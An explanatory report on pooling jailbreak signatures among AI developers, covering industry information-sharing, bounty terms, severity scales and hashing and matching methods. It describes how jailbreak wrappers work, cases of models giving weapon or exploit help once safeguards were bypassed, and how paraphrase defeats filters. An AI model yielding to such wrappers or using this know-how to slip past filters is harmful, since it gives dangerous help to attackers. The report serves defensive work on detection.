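# Shared signature databases for jailbreaks and dangerous outputs across AI developers

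## What a shared signature database is

A shared signature database for AI misuse is a store in which AI developers would pool compact records of known attacks on their models and of harmful material the models have produced. Each record, called a signature, is a fingerprint of one such attack or output that lets a computer recognise it or things like it. If one company catches an attack and adds its signature, the other companies could stop the same attack the first time it reaches them.

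Other industries have run such databases for years. Antivirus firms recognise malicious files by signature, and members of the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) share fingerprints of terrorist and violent extremist material. AI developers have part of this arrangement in place. In March 2025, the six members of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), an industry body, agreed to share information about jailbreaks and other threats, according to its *FMF Information Sharing* page.

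### Jailbreaks and dangerous outputs

Developers train their chatbots to refuse certain requests, such as those for help building a weapon. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to give help that its safeguards should block. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), explains that in the simplest cases the user wraps the forbidden request in extra text, and the model answers the whole prompt even though it would have refused the request alone. Some jailbreaks work for only one or a few requests, while a universal jailbreak works for many different harmful requests, often with the same wrapper. Signatures are attractive mainly because of this reuse, since a computer can look up any text that people copy and paste.

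Universal jailbreaks are also the ones that worry developers most. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, argue that a novice cannot check a model's chemistry and so needs reliable answers to nearly every question along the way. According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), that would take dozens of queries over weeks or months. Each time an attacker reuses the same wrapper, the defender has another chance to notice it.

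A dangerous output is text, code, an image or other material from a model that would help someone do serious harm, or that is itself illegal. Jailbreaks often produce dangerous outputs, but some only get a model to swear, and a badly guarded model may give dangerous material in reply to a plain question. A filter also cannot always detect the danger from the text alone. In July 2026 Anthropic sorted cybersecurity requests into four classes, from prohibited to benign, and the middle two include work that both attackers and defenders do. That classification distinguishes a lawful security test from a break-in by who is doing it and with whose permission, facts that a fingerprint does not contain.

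Jailbreaks still sometimes work on the newest models. In the November 2026 results from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons had a 1.4% chance of success against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance against Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

### Where a developer can check

A developer can look for trouble in the prompt as it arrives, in the answer as it leaves, and in the logs afterwards.

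A check on the prompt can stop an attack before the model writes anything. The usual tool is a classifier, a trained model that judges whether to block a prompt or an output. Sharma and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, used one classifier for prompts and another for answers. The second scored each answer piece by piece as the model produced it, and stopped the model midway if the score passed a threshold. With both classifiers, the system refused over 95% of the jailbreak attempts that the team had kept out of training, compared with 14% for the model without them.

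*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), also from Anthropic, found that some harmful answers look innocent to a filter that checks them without the prompt. The replacement it describes checks the answer together with the prompt. Paid testers found 2 serious vulnerabilities in the replacement over 226,000 attempts, compared with 13 over 695,000 for the older design. That is about half as many per attempt, though the ratio is rough because the newer design had only two. The finding is a problem for signature databases, because a signature made from such an answer alone would be a record of innocent-looking text.

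A developer can run slower, more powerful checks on its logs than on live traffic because nobody is waiting for a reply. Anthropic's safeguards report describes using such checks to find jailbreaks already in circulation. Checking logs cannot undo an answer that a user has already received, but when another company shares a new signature, the developer can search last month's traffic for it, which live checks cannot do.

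Signature matching would be part of the detection layer of a developer's protections and would leave the other layers unchanged. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) lists detection as one of five families of protection, alongside measures such as training models to refuse and restricting access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) also includes blocking safeguards and monitoring among its defences.

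### One entry from start to finish

In a harmless, made-up example, two companies, Alder and Birch, run assistants that must never reveal the ending of a detective novel. A user of Alder's assistant pastes in a long paragraph about a retired lighthouse keeper before asking who the murderer is, and the assistant tells them.

Alder first has to catch this. Its overnight log check flags an answer that names a murderer. An employee tries the paragraph on other novels and it works on all of them, so in this example it is a universal jailbreak. Real developers also pay outsiders to report such jailbreaks. In 2025, Anthropic offered between $1,500 and $26,000 for a universal jailbreak of its weapons safeguards.

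Alder then chooses how to make a signature. An exact hash is a cryptographic fingerprint that matches only identical data, so changing one comma in the lighthouse paragraph produces a completely different fingerprint. A similarity hash (usually called a perceptual hash for images and video) stays similar when the item changes slightly. An embedding is a list of numbers in which a model encodes a text's meaning, so that similar texts get similar numbers. Alder would probably also attach notes recording the date, the model, and what the paragraph got the model to do.

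Alder sends the record to the pool, which passes it on to Birch. Somebody should review the record in between, because a careless member might submit a paragraph that thousands of people use innocently, and a malicious member might do so on purpose. Submitting doctored entries to make a shared database, or a filter trained on it, malfunction is called poisoning.

Birch now computes the same kind of fingerprint for each incoming prompt and compares it with the list. Suppose a Birch user pastes the paragraph with the lighthouse keeper changed to a miller. This is a variant, a changed version of a known attack that still does the same thing. An exact hash misses it, but an embedding may well catch it, depending on how close a match Birch requires. If a student pastes the original paragraph and asks why it fools chatbots, the embedding flags a harmless prompt. The exact hash might flag it too,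 if Birch fingerprints passages as well as whole prompts.

Birch has to decide what the match triggers. It could block the prompt, queue the conversation for a person to read, or check what else the account has been doing. The response can be very mild. In one system that Cunningham and colleagues tested, the first classifier, which used little compute, flagged about 10% of traffic, and the only consequence was that a better classifier examined that traffic more closely. When a classifier blocks a request to Claude Fable 5, a model that Anthropic released in June 2026, the user gets a notice and a less capable model handles the request, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

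Birch would choose better if the entry came with a grade, since a low grade might justify a line in a log, while a high one might justify locking the account. Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* that the FMF has proposed a common rating based on capability gains, scope and ease of deployment. Anthropic's July draft covers only cybersecurity and has five levels, each meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

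### Three meanings of "sharing jailbreaks"

So far Alder has shared a signature, so Birch never sees the lighthouse paragraph itself. Alder prefers this because sharing a working jailbreak is risky. Birch can recognise the paragraph and close variants of it, but can learn little else from the record.

Alder could instead give Birch the full example, including the prompt and the answer, to help train Birch's own classifier. People who call for more sharing often mean this. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, ask developers to exchange jailbreak datasets routinely, and propose an independent clearinghouse that would host them securely for classifier training. They also say that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. If that holds up, a full example is much more useful to a developer than its fingerprint,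 though it is also much more useful to anyone who steals it.

Or Alder could share indicators about the person behind the attack, such as the payment card, the network address and the pattern of sign-ups. Rewording the paragraph would not help the attacker avoid a match on a stolen card. But these records concern people, some of whom will be innocent, so they raise privacy questions that a hash of a paragraph mostly avoids.

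The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) agreement allows for more than one of these. The FMF's February 2026 *Progress Update* puts jailbreak "artifacts" under vulnerabilities and information about threat actors under a separate heading. It also mentions that member firms have exchanged "jailbreak repositories". The phrase suggests collections of whole examples more than lists of fingerprints, though the update does not describe their contents.

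None of the three is the same as reporting an incident. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from an FMF presentation at the US standards agency, describes information sharing as a continuing exchange in several directions, while an incident report is a formal notice to an authority after something has gone wrong.

### Detection rate and false positive rate

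Any filter, whether it uses signatures or a classifier, makes two kinds of mistake. Suppose Birch's filter sees a million harmless prompts and 100 jailbreaks in a day, with these invented results:

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Jailbreaks | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless prompts | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

The detection rate is the share of harmful items that the filter catches, here 95 out of 100, or 95%. A false positive is a harmless item that the filter wrongly flags or blocks. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that are false positives, here 1,000 out of a million, or 0.1%. Even at these rates, 1,000 of the 1,095 flags fell on harmless prompts, because harmless prompts outnumber jailbreaks ten thousand to one. Birch can tolerate these errors if a flag leads to a second check. If a flag locks the account, and each prompt came from a different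 person, Birch has locked out more than ten innocent users for every attacker.

A detection rate is close to useless without a false positive rate, because a filter that blocks everything would catch every attack. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) reports both. Retraining a detector every week on its own labels cut the share of missed attacks from 4% to 0.3%, at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) launched a safety index in December 2026 that also scores models on both together, refusing harmful requests and still answering harmless ones.

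Developers more often publish the share of real traffic that a filter refuses. Sharma and colleagues reported an extra 0.38% of traffic refused, and Cunningham and colleagues lowered this to 0.05%. Some of those refusals will have been correct, so this share is not exactly the false positive rate. But when nearly all traffic is harmless, the false positive rate cannot be much higher than the share refused.

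A stricter threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless requests. Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin, to be surer of stopping the harmful ones. In June 2026, after Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier against it. Anthropic wrote that the classifier blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic later loosened its biology classifier so that it would flag far fewer harmless questions.

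### Past attacks, and other companies' attacks

That 99% is the detection rate for one known technique and does not measure how well new ones would be detected. A signature database has the same problem to a greater degree, because it contains only what has already happened. Antivirus firms had to ask whether a record of past attacks could stop future ones when they faced polymorphic malware, malicious software that changes its appearance from copy to copy while doing the same thing. Jailbreaks are written in ordinary language, which is easy to reword. But many people who use jailbreaks did not write them and may not bother to change them, so signatures may still catch those copies.

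The other half of the question is whether pooling adds anything to what each company already has. Alder will fix its own hole with or without a pool; Anthropic says that it can often adjust its classifiers to a new vulnerability within one to ten days. Any gain would go to Birch, and only if its own filter would have missed the lighthouse paragraph. Companies' safeguards differ widely. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the testing group FAR.AI measured what it would cost an attacker to reliably jailbreak four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be broken for less than $300, while the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the test. On those results, the companies with the weakest filters have the most to gain from other companies' signatures, but they would have to join the pool and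 run the matching themselves. Google, which makes Gemini, is one of the six firms that the Frontier Model Forum counts as members, but Grok's developer is not.

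## What AI developers already share, and how jailbreaks reach them

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) agreement lets Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI share jailbreaks with one another. A member can share a jailbreak only after learning of it, and outsiders who find one often have trouble reporting it to the affected company.

### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

Before the members signed the agreement in March 2025, the FMF had tested briefings on material they had already published, including several jailbreaks from Anthropic, according to Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The agreement gave them legal protection to share more. Sharing is voluntary and covers vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks; threats, such as information about attackers; and capabilities of concern, which are things a model can do that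 might cause large-scale harm, such as helping to develop a biological weapon.

A jailbreak signature would clearly belong with the vulnerabilities, but a signature of a dangerous output has no obvious place, although a member could perhaps share one as evidence of a capability of concern. The FMF also limits the agreement to key risks to national security and public safety, so a jailbreak that only produces abusive messages probably falls outside it.

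The FMF's issue brief of May 2026, which has the same title as its slides for NIST, lists nine ways a member may use the information it receives: to detect threats, monitor for misuse, strengthen safeguards, look for weaknesses in its own systems, prepare for incidents, evaluate models, develop models more safely, do safety research and write internal safety policies. Checking incoming prompts against another company's signatures would fit easily under safeguards or monitoring, so the limits on use would not prevent the six from starting a signature database. The entry on model development also allows members to generate synthetic training data to close a known safety gap, so a company that received one jailbreak could make many training examples from it.

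The February 2026 update from the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, mentions "jailbreak repositories", so AI developers may already have something like a shared signature database. It also refers to guidance on model outputs and to evaluation datasets, which the FMF developed for prompts that both honest and malicious users might send. In the May brief, the FMF credits the first year of sharing with concrete safety improvements at member firms, but it does not name any.

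Neither document gives the number of jailbreaks the members have exchanged. Outsiders also cannot learn whether members share jailbreaks as full prompts, written descriptions or fingerprints, how long a jailbreak takes to reach the other five companies, or how many attacks anyone has blocked as a result. The FMF's publications are consistent with either an occasional email or an automated feed, but only the feed would work like a signature database. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) asked the members to publish how much they use the channel.

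In April 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it was sharing information about adversarial distillation through the FMF, according to Roya News' *Rare alliance between major U.S. artificial intelligence companies*. In adversarial distillation, a rival copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. US officials estimate that the practice costs Silicon Valley billions of dollars a year, so FMF members have a commercial reason to keep sharing this information. In February the FMF planned a pilot with companies outside the forum, and in May it still described expanding to other developers as future work.

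### From an outside finder to a developer

Suppose an outsider finds the lighthouse paragraph before Alder does, and it also works on Birch's assistant. Barton-Cooper and Gleave explain why people who find real jailbreaks often cannot tell every affected company. Both writers have a stake in the matter, since Barton-Cooper reports jailbreaks as an independent researcher and Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers. But much of their evidence comes from the companies' published terms, which anyone can check.

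They found only two developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, with any concrete route for reporting a jailbreak. Each runs a bug bounty programme that pays outsiders for reporting jailbreaks that yield help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Once the company accepts an applicant, they sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) and can submit jailbreaks, which the company grades against criteria the applicant cannot see. Anthropic's terms forbid participants from disclosing any jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", outside the programme without express consent. OpenAI's NDA covers every prompt, answer, finding and message.

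If Alder ran such a bounty, the finder might collect the reward and then be unable to warn Birch. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call this legally ambiguous, because the terms do not clearly allow a finder to report a jailbreak to a second affected company. The terms they quote bind the finder, so Alder could presumably still tell Birch itself, through the FMF if both were members. But Birch's protection would then depend on Alder choosing to reveal that someone had broken Alder's safeguards.

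Some secrecy is sensible, because anyone can use a working jailbreak that is published before the developer has blocked it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking. This risk is a reason to delay publication, but a poor reason to stop a finder from privately warning another company with the same vulnerability.

A second Anthropic programme suggests that the company could relax the terms. Anthropic opened it in mid-2026 for jailbreaks that get its Claude Fable 5 model to help with cyberattacks. This one pays nothing, but anyone can submit without an NDA, publish after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and report the same jailbreak to other developers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure, since Anthropic opened the programme after the US government forced Fable 5 offline over a jailbreak.

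At other developers, someone who reports a jailbreak may get no reply from a person. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (the maker of Grok) exclude jailbreaks from their schemes for reporting security flaws. SpaceXAI directs reports about its models to an email address. Barton-Cooper emailed that address in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak and included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step help with a chemical weapon, but received only an automated reply.

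Google argues that disclosure programmes are the wrong tool for jailbreaks, because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". This argument has some merit, since a programmer can often fix a software flaw permanently with a patch, whereas a jailbreak exploits the rough boundary a model has learned between requests to answer and requests to refuse. CNAS points out that better training data can sharpen that boundary but never make it perfect. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that a few examples can be enough to block a whole class of jailbreaks, but this means blocking known ways of exploiting the weakness, which is much easier than removing it. A signature database is meant only to block known jailbreaks, so Google's objection is a weak reason to keep reports out of one.

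Google instead relies on buttons in its products that let users mark an answer as unsafe or report it as illegal. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried both and found nowhere to describe the jailbreak and no promise of a response. At best, each report would give Google one dangerous output.

Google and SpaceXAI are among the companies that make outside reporting hardest. They also made the two models whose safeguards failed in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, so they could learn the most from such reports.

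People who find jailbreaks but dislike the NDA, or cannot get into a bounty program, often post them on X. A public post reaches every developer at once, but it also reaches everyone who wants to misuse their models. Other jailbreaks come from government testers. The UK's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours of starting work, according to CNAS.

### The Fable 5 suspension

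When a report does reach a developer, the developer has to decide how serious it is. In June 2026, Anthropic and the US government disagreed about this so strongly that a widely used model went offline.

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June as the version of Mythos 5 with safeguards. It considered Mythos 5 better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Within days, US officials learned that Amazon researchers had got past the safeguards and used Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone. Fable 5 became available again on 1 July.

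According to CNAS, the department acted when Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access. The administration said the report came from a "highly credible trusted partner", while Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and said it had received only verbal evidence. Anthropic later tested the findings on other models and found that several weaker ones could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic ran these tests in its own defence, although it reviewed the Amazon report with the government and Amazon.

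Officials and Anthropic were partly arguing about different things. Officials had reason to worry that someone had broken the safeguards at all, since the same safeguards limited the public's access to Mythos 5's abilities. Anthropic pointed to how little the attackers had gained. Without an agreed scale, neither side could show that the other was giving its own concern too much weight.

### Grading a jailbreak

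Anthropic began drafting such a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners while the model was offline. SecurityBrief UK reported on the result, Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), on 3 July.

A grader scores the jailbreak on four axes. Capability gain measures how much it lets attackers do beyond what their existing tools allow, and output that matches or greatly speeds up an expert's work gets the top score of 4. Breadth is the number of different tasks or targets it works on, and a jailbreak that works on a single vulnerability scores 0. Ease of weaponization measures how little effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to turn the jailbreak into a working attack. Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain it. A public jailbreak gets the top score, while one that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter is keeping confidential, scores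 0.

The grader adds up the scores to reach one of five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic would allow graders to raise that level, for instance if no quick fix exists or if the jailbreak is more dangerous when combined with another, but never to lower it.

One of the draft's examples uses Log4Shell, a flaw disclosed in December 2021 in a common piece of logging software. If someone had jailbroken a model at the time and got it to find Log4Shell when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large, and the grader would have scored the other three axes and added up the scores. If someone jailbroke a model today and got the same answer, the capability gain would be zero, because every security scanner already detects Log4Shell. A zero on that axis ends the scoring, so the jailbreak would get CJS-0 even though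 the model had done the same thing.

A shared database would therefore need a grading date for each entry, and someone would have to regrade entries as ordinary tools improve. It might also need a separate grade for each company, because capability gain depends on the model behind the safeguards. A jailbreak that is critical on Alder's powerful model could be informational on Birch's weaker one. Discoverability varies less between companies because it depends mostly on the jailbreak itself. It is also a rough guide to how useful a signature would be, since many people will paste a public jailbreak word for word, while one that took months to find and stayed secret may never turn up at a second company.

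On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon jailbreak would score at or near zero for capability gain, so the scale would have supported Anthropic in the dispute that led to it. A reader might suspect that Anthropic chose the axis for that reason. But CNAS had proposed nearly the same test on 26 June, four days before Anthropic published its outline. The two schemes overlap a good deal:

| Question for the grader | CJS draft | CNAS |
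|---|---|---|
| What can attackers do that they could not do before? | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How many kinds of request does it work on? | Breadth | Universality |
| How easily can attackers get hold of it? | Discoverability | Diffusion |
| How much effort does an attack then take? | Ease of weaponization | Partly under diffusion |
| Does it keep working through long conversations and multi-step tasks? | No separate axis | Depth |

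Depth is a useful addition because a jailbreak that works for one reply gives an attacker much less than one that keeps working while the model carries out a task over several hours. CNAS intended its axes to cover every kind of danger, including weapons, but it offered no points or levels, so two graders could agree on all four axes and still disagree about the total.

Neither scheme measures how many companies' models a jailbreak works on, which is the most important information for a shared database. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, the scoring method of a bounty programme for AI flaws, gives a score from 0 to 10 that combines the range of models and vendors affected, the range of subjects, and the danger of the output. An entry in a shared database could include a similar count of affected companies, which would rise as members tested the jailbreak and found that it worked on their own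 models.

A common scale also leaves open who applies it. Developers currently grade the jailbreaks of their own models, and they have a motive to grade low because they like to advertise how well their models withstand testing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want finders to be able to appeal to an independent expert, with published figures on how often a company overrules the expert. The FMF has proposed its own rating, which Ferreira likens to CVSS, the standard scoring system for software vulnerabilities. This rating would have the advantage of coming from the body through which OpenAI and Meta already exchange jailbreaks with the other developers. Anthropic named neither company as a partner in its draft.

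### Who else might take in reports

Several groups have proposed bodies that would receive jailbreaks or reports of related incidents from outside the companies. The proposals differ most in what these bodies would pass on.

The independent clearinghouse that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose comes closest to a shared database. It would accept reports year-round from users and researchers whose identity it had checked, and grade the reports on a single scale. It would notify every affected developer and the relevant parts of government at the same time. Developers would have a limited period to fix the problem before the finder could publish. The clearinghouse would also pass on jailbreaks and training datasets, and publish how often each model is jailbroken and how long fixes take. Participating developers would pay the bounties. In the example, the finder of the lighthouse paragraph would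 submit it once, and the clearinghouse would notify Alder and Birch at the same time.

The model for reporting AI flaws through a central body is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which has coordinated fixes for software flaws between the people who find them and vendors since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from six American universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports of AI flaws into CERT/CC's existing process. The tool is already available, and software companies already deal with CERT/CC. But it distributes reports for people to read and act on, so each developer would still have to make its own signatures. It also depends on AI developers choosing to respond, and several of them do not accept jailbreak reports even when finders send them directly.

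The Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 120 technology organisations around the chipmaker Nvidia, announced a third plan in August 2026. Its Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) would collect confidential reports of AI security incidents and near misses (Muncaster, 2026, *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*). It might then publish tests, detection rules, machine-readable policies and guidance. Of everything in these proposals, detection rules are the closest to signatures because members could load them directly into a filter, but publishing them would also show attackers what to avoid.

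SAFE, though, is mainly about AI agents that go wrong. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Muncaster that such failures often have "no signature to match and no fix to deploy", because an agent may behave differently each time. That is a fair objection to fingerprinting an agent's behaviour, but it applies less to jailbreaks, since people reuse the same text.

CNAS wants the US government to run a standing process for jailbreak reports through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the Commerce Department, and the National Security Agency (NSA). Officials would reproduce each jailbreak and its variants, test them on models across the industry, judge their severity and decide what to make public. The tests would show which companies' models share a vulnerability, which the finder and the company whose model was first jailbroken may never learn otherwise.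 However, the information would circulate mainly within government, and CNAS describes no feed to developers beyond monthly meetings about whether attackers or defenders are ahead.

After the suspension, Anthropic promised to notify government counterparts quickly of significant jailbreaks and to share the safeguards it builds in response. It also promised to take part in a federal clearinghouse for cybersecurity vulnerabilities that an executive order of 2 June had set up.

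### Why developers hold back

Developers would have to contribute information to these bodies as well as use them. The FMF acknowledges in its brief that sharing depends on trust, and that companies will share less if they expect it to bring regulatory penalties, lawsuits or a competitive disadvantage. It is particularly wary of arrangements in which telling other companies about a problem also triggers a duty to report it to the authorities. It prefers formal reports for serious incidents and voluntary sharing for near misses and early warnings.

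The Fable 5 case makes that worry easy to understand. One FMF member found a jailbreak in another member's model, the government heard of it, and the member whose model was jailbroken lost its newest product for nineteen days. No published account traces the report through the FMF channel, but a company deciding whether to tell its competitors about a vulnerability in its own model now has an example of what can follow. CNAS's proposal has the same problem, because CAISI is part of the department that issued the order.

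The FMF's other concern is that members who share too freely could overwhelm one another with reports that lack context or any indication of which matter. Signatures would reduce this burden, since a computer can compare a prompt with thousands of them and nobody has to read an entry until something matches. Grades would help with the rest, provided members trust one another's grading enough to act on it.

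## How a prompt is turned into a signature and matched

After Alder catches the lighthouse paragraph, it can turn the paragraph into a signature in at least five ways. These range from exact hashes, the narrowest, to embeddings, the broadest. A broader signature tends to match more reworded versions of the paragraph, but also to flag more harmless prompts.

### Exact hashes

SHA-256, a widely used exact hash, turns text of any length into 256 ones and zeros, or 32 bytes. Alder runs the paragraph through it and sends the result to the pool. Birch runs incoming text through the same function and looks up the result in a table. A million entries fit into 32 megabytes, and looking up a hash among them takes about as long as it would among a thousand. Two different texts practically never get the same hash, so Birch will flag only word-for-word copies.

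People who use a universal jailbreak add their own request after the wrapper, so the hash of the whole prompt differs each time even if the wrapper stays the same. Birch can still match the wrapper by hashing each paragraph separately, but this will also flag the curious student.

The two companies can match slightly more copies by normalising the text before hashing it, which means removing differences that don't matter. Their software might put everything in lower case, shorten every run of spaces to one, delete punctuation and invisible characters, and replace look-alike letters from other alphabets with ordinary ones. The entry still takes 32 bytes, and normalising takes very little computation. A copy that picked up curly quotation marks in a word processor now matches, though the version about a miller still doesn't.

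Normalising merges some texts that differ in meaning. "The butler did it." and "The butler did it?" get the same hash, which would rarely matter for a 200-word paragraph but could for a very short entry. Both companies also have to normalise text in exactly the same way. If Alder strips accents and Birch does not, Alder's entry for a text containing "café" will not match the same text at Birch, and nobody will see an error message.

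### Similarity hashes

A similarity hash compares texts by how many small pieces they have in common. Here is a harmless sentence of 20 words:

> The retired keeper climbed the stairs every evening to light the lamp before the fishing boats came home from sea.

It contains 18 overlapping groups of three words, from "the retired keeper" to "home from sea". Changing "light" to "trim" removes the three groups that contain "light" and creates three new ones. The two versions share 15 groups, and 21 different groups occur in one version or the other. The shared fraction is their Jaccard overlap:

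J = groups in both texts / groups in either text = 15/21 ≈ 0.71

Computing the overlap directly requires both texts, and Alder would prefer not to send the paragraph. MinHash, a method designed by the computer scientist Andrei Broder and others, estimates the overlap from fingerprints instead. According to *Set Similarity Search Beyond MinHash* (2016), its first large use was removing near-duplicate pages from AltaVista's search results.

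MinHash assigns every word group a random-looking number and keeps only the smallest number in each text. Each of the 21 groups is equally likely to have the smallest number of all. The two texts have the same minimum if that group is one of the 15 they share, and different minima if it is one of the other six. The chance that the two fingerprints agree is therefore 15/21, the same as the overlap. *In Defense of MinHash Over SimHash* (Shrivastava and Li, 2014) gives this as a general rule for any two sets.

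A single minimum gives little information about overlap, so the software repeats the process with many different hash functions. With 128 functions and four bytes per minimum, an entry takes 512 bytes. The edited sentence should match the original on about 91 of the 128 minima, give or take five. If Birch flags anything with an estimated overlap of at least 0.6, which requires 77 matches, it would almost always catch this edit.

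The same number of edits reduces the overlap less in a longer text. Suppose the lighthouse paragraph has 200 words and "keeper" appears in five well-separated places. Changing all five to "miller" alters 15 of its 198 groups, and the overlap is still 0.86. But a thorough rewording defeats MinHash because few groups of three words survive it.

Birch can avoid comparing every prompt with every entry by joining the minima in groups of five to make keys and keeping 20 tables of these keys. It then fully compares a prompt with an entry only if they share at least one key. For an overlap of J, the chance that they share a key is 1 − (1 − J⁵)²⁰, which is 98% at an overlap of 0.71 and 5% at 0.3.

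MinHash can also flag harmless text that happens to share wording with an entry, such as a standard letter or a quoted passage. The risk depends on the size of the pieces. *Near-Duplicate Text Alignment under Weighted Jaccard Similarity* (Zhang, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) compares "I read about Einstein in a book" with two other sentences, using single words as the pieces. "I studied Einstein through a book" and "I roamed about in a castle" both score 4/9, because "I", "about", "in" and "a" count as much as "Einstein". Giving common words almost no weight raises the first score to about 0.5 and cuts the second to nearly zero. Using three-word groups would reduce both scores to zero, including the one for the sentence that is similar in meaning, because neither sentence shares a three-word group with the original.

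A second difficulty is that the paragraph may be a small part of a long prompt. An unchanged 200-word paragraph inside a 1,000-word prompt has an overlap of only 0.2 with the whole prompt. Birch therefore has to compare the entry with passages of the prompt, and 1,000 words contain about 500,000 passages. Neighbouring passages usually have the same minimum, because adding a word seldom introduces a smaller number, so Zhang and colleagues' algorithm stores passages that share a minimum as a group. For a text of n words, the number of passages grows with n², while the number of groups grows roughly in line with n + n log f, where f is how often the most common word appears.

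Their search needs only the minima of the target text. If Birch had indexed last month's logs this way, it could search them for the lighthouse paragraph using only Alder's 128 numbers.

SimHash is another similarity hash, based on the angles between vectors. The software first turns the text into a vector, or list of numbers. The simplest vector has one position for every possible word group, with a 1 if the group occurs and a 0 if it does not. The software then draws a random vector, multiplies the two lists position by position, adds up the results and records only whether the total is positive. Each random vector gives one bit, so 64 of them give a fingerprint of 8 bytes.

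Each random vector in effect defines a flat cut through the space, and the bit records which side of the cut the text is on. Two texts get different bits only if the cut passes between them, which is more likely when the angle θ between their vectors is wide:

chance that a bit agrees = 1 − θ/π

Programmers usually express the angle by its cosine, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. A cosine of 0.95 means an angle of about 18 degrees, so about 10% of the bits should differ, or 6.5 out of 64. A cosine of 0.5 means an angle of 60 degrees, so about 21 bits should differ. The two versions of the lighthouse sentence have 18 groups each and share 15 of them, so their cosine is 0.83 and about 12 bits should differ.

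MinHash is probably the better choice for fingerprints of word groups. On six datasets, Shrivastava and Li found that MinHash had to examine fewer entries than SimHash to find the same share of true near neighbours, even though they measured nearness by cosine similarity, which should have favoured SimHash. But SimHash entries can be much smaller, and SimHash works on any list of numbers, including an embedding.

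### Moving the threshold

A similarity hash never returns a plain yes or no, so Birch has to choose how many differing bits it will accept. These are the chances for a 64-bit SimHash and a single entry:

| Flag if at most this many bits differ | Close copy (cosine 0.95) | Loosely similar text (cosine 0.5) |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 10% | under 0.001% |
| 6 | 53% | under 0.001% |
| 10 | 95% | 0.1% |
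| 15 | over 99.9% | 6% |

Raising the limit from 3 to 10 bits lets Birch catch nearly all close copies while still flagging almost nothing else. Raising it to 15 catches a few more close copies, as well as more heavily edited attacks. At 10 bits, Birch would catch the one-word edit of the 20-word sentence only about a third of the time. But if 10,000 harmless prompts a day were loosely similar to the entry, going from 10 to 15 bits would increase false alarms from about 12 a day to about 580.

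The table covers one entry, and every further entry gives each harmless prompt another chance to match. A threshold that worked for 50 entries may be far too loose for 50,000. Birch should therefore test each new batch of entries on a sample of its own harmless traffic before acting on matches. It could also set two thresholds, blocking prompts that are very close to an entry and sending more distant matches to a slower check.

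### Written rules

A person can write a rule describing what to look for instead of using a computed fingerprint. The simplest rules list keywords or use regular expressions, which are patterns such as "the word *keeper* followed within ten words by *lamp*". A computer can check these rules in about a millisecond, according to Nova Hunting's *Nova-tracer Skill*. Most of the effort goes into writing each rule by hand and updating it as attacks change.

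*Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (Jaiswal, Pratap and colleagues, 2026) lists the weaknesses of such filters as high false positive rates, easy evasion by paraphrase and no grasp of meaning. A rule that matches the word "jailbreak" will flag journalists, students and people asking about jailbreaking their phones, and will miss any attacker who does not use the word.

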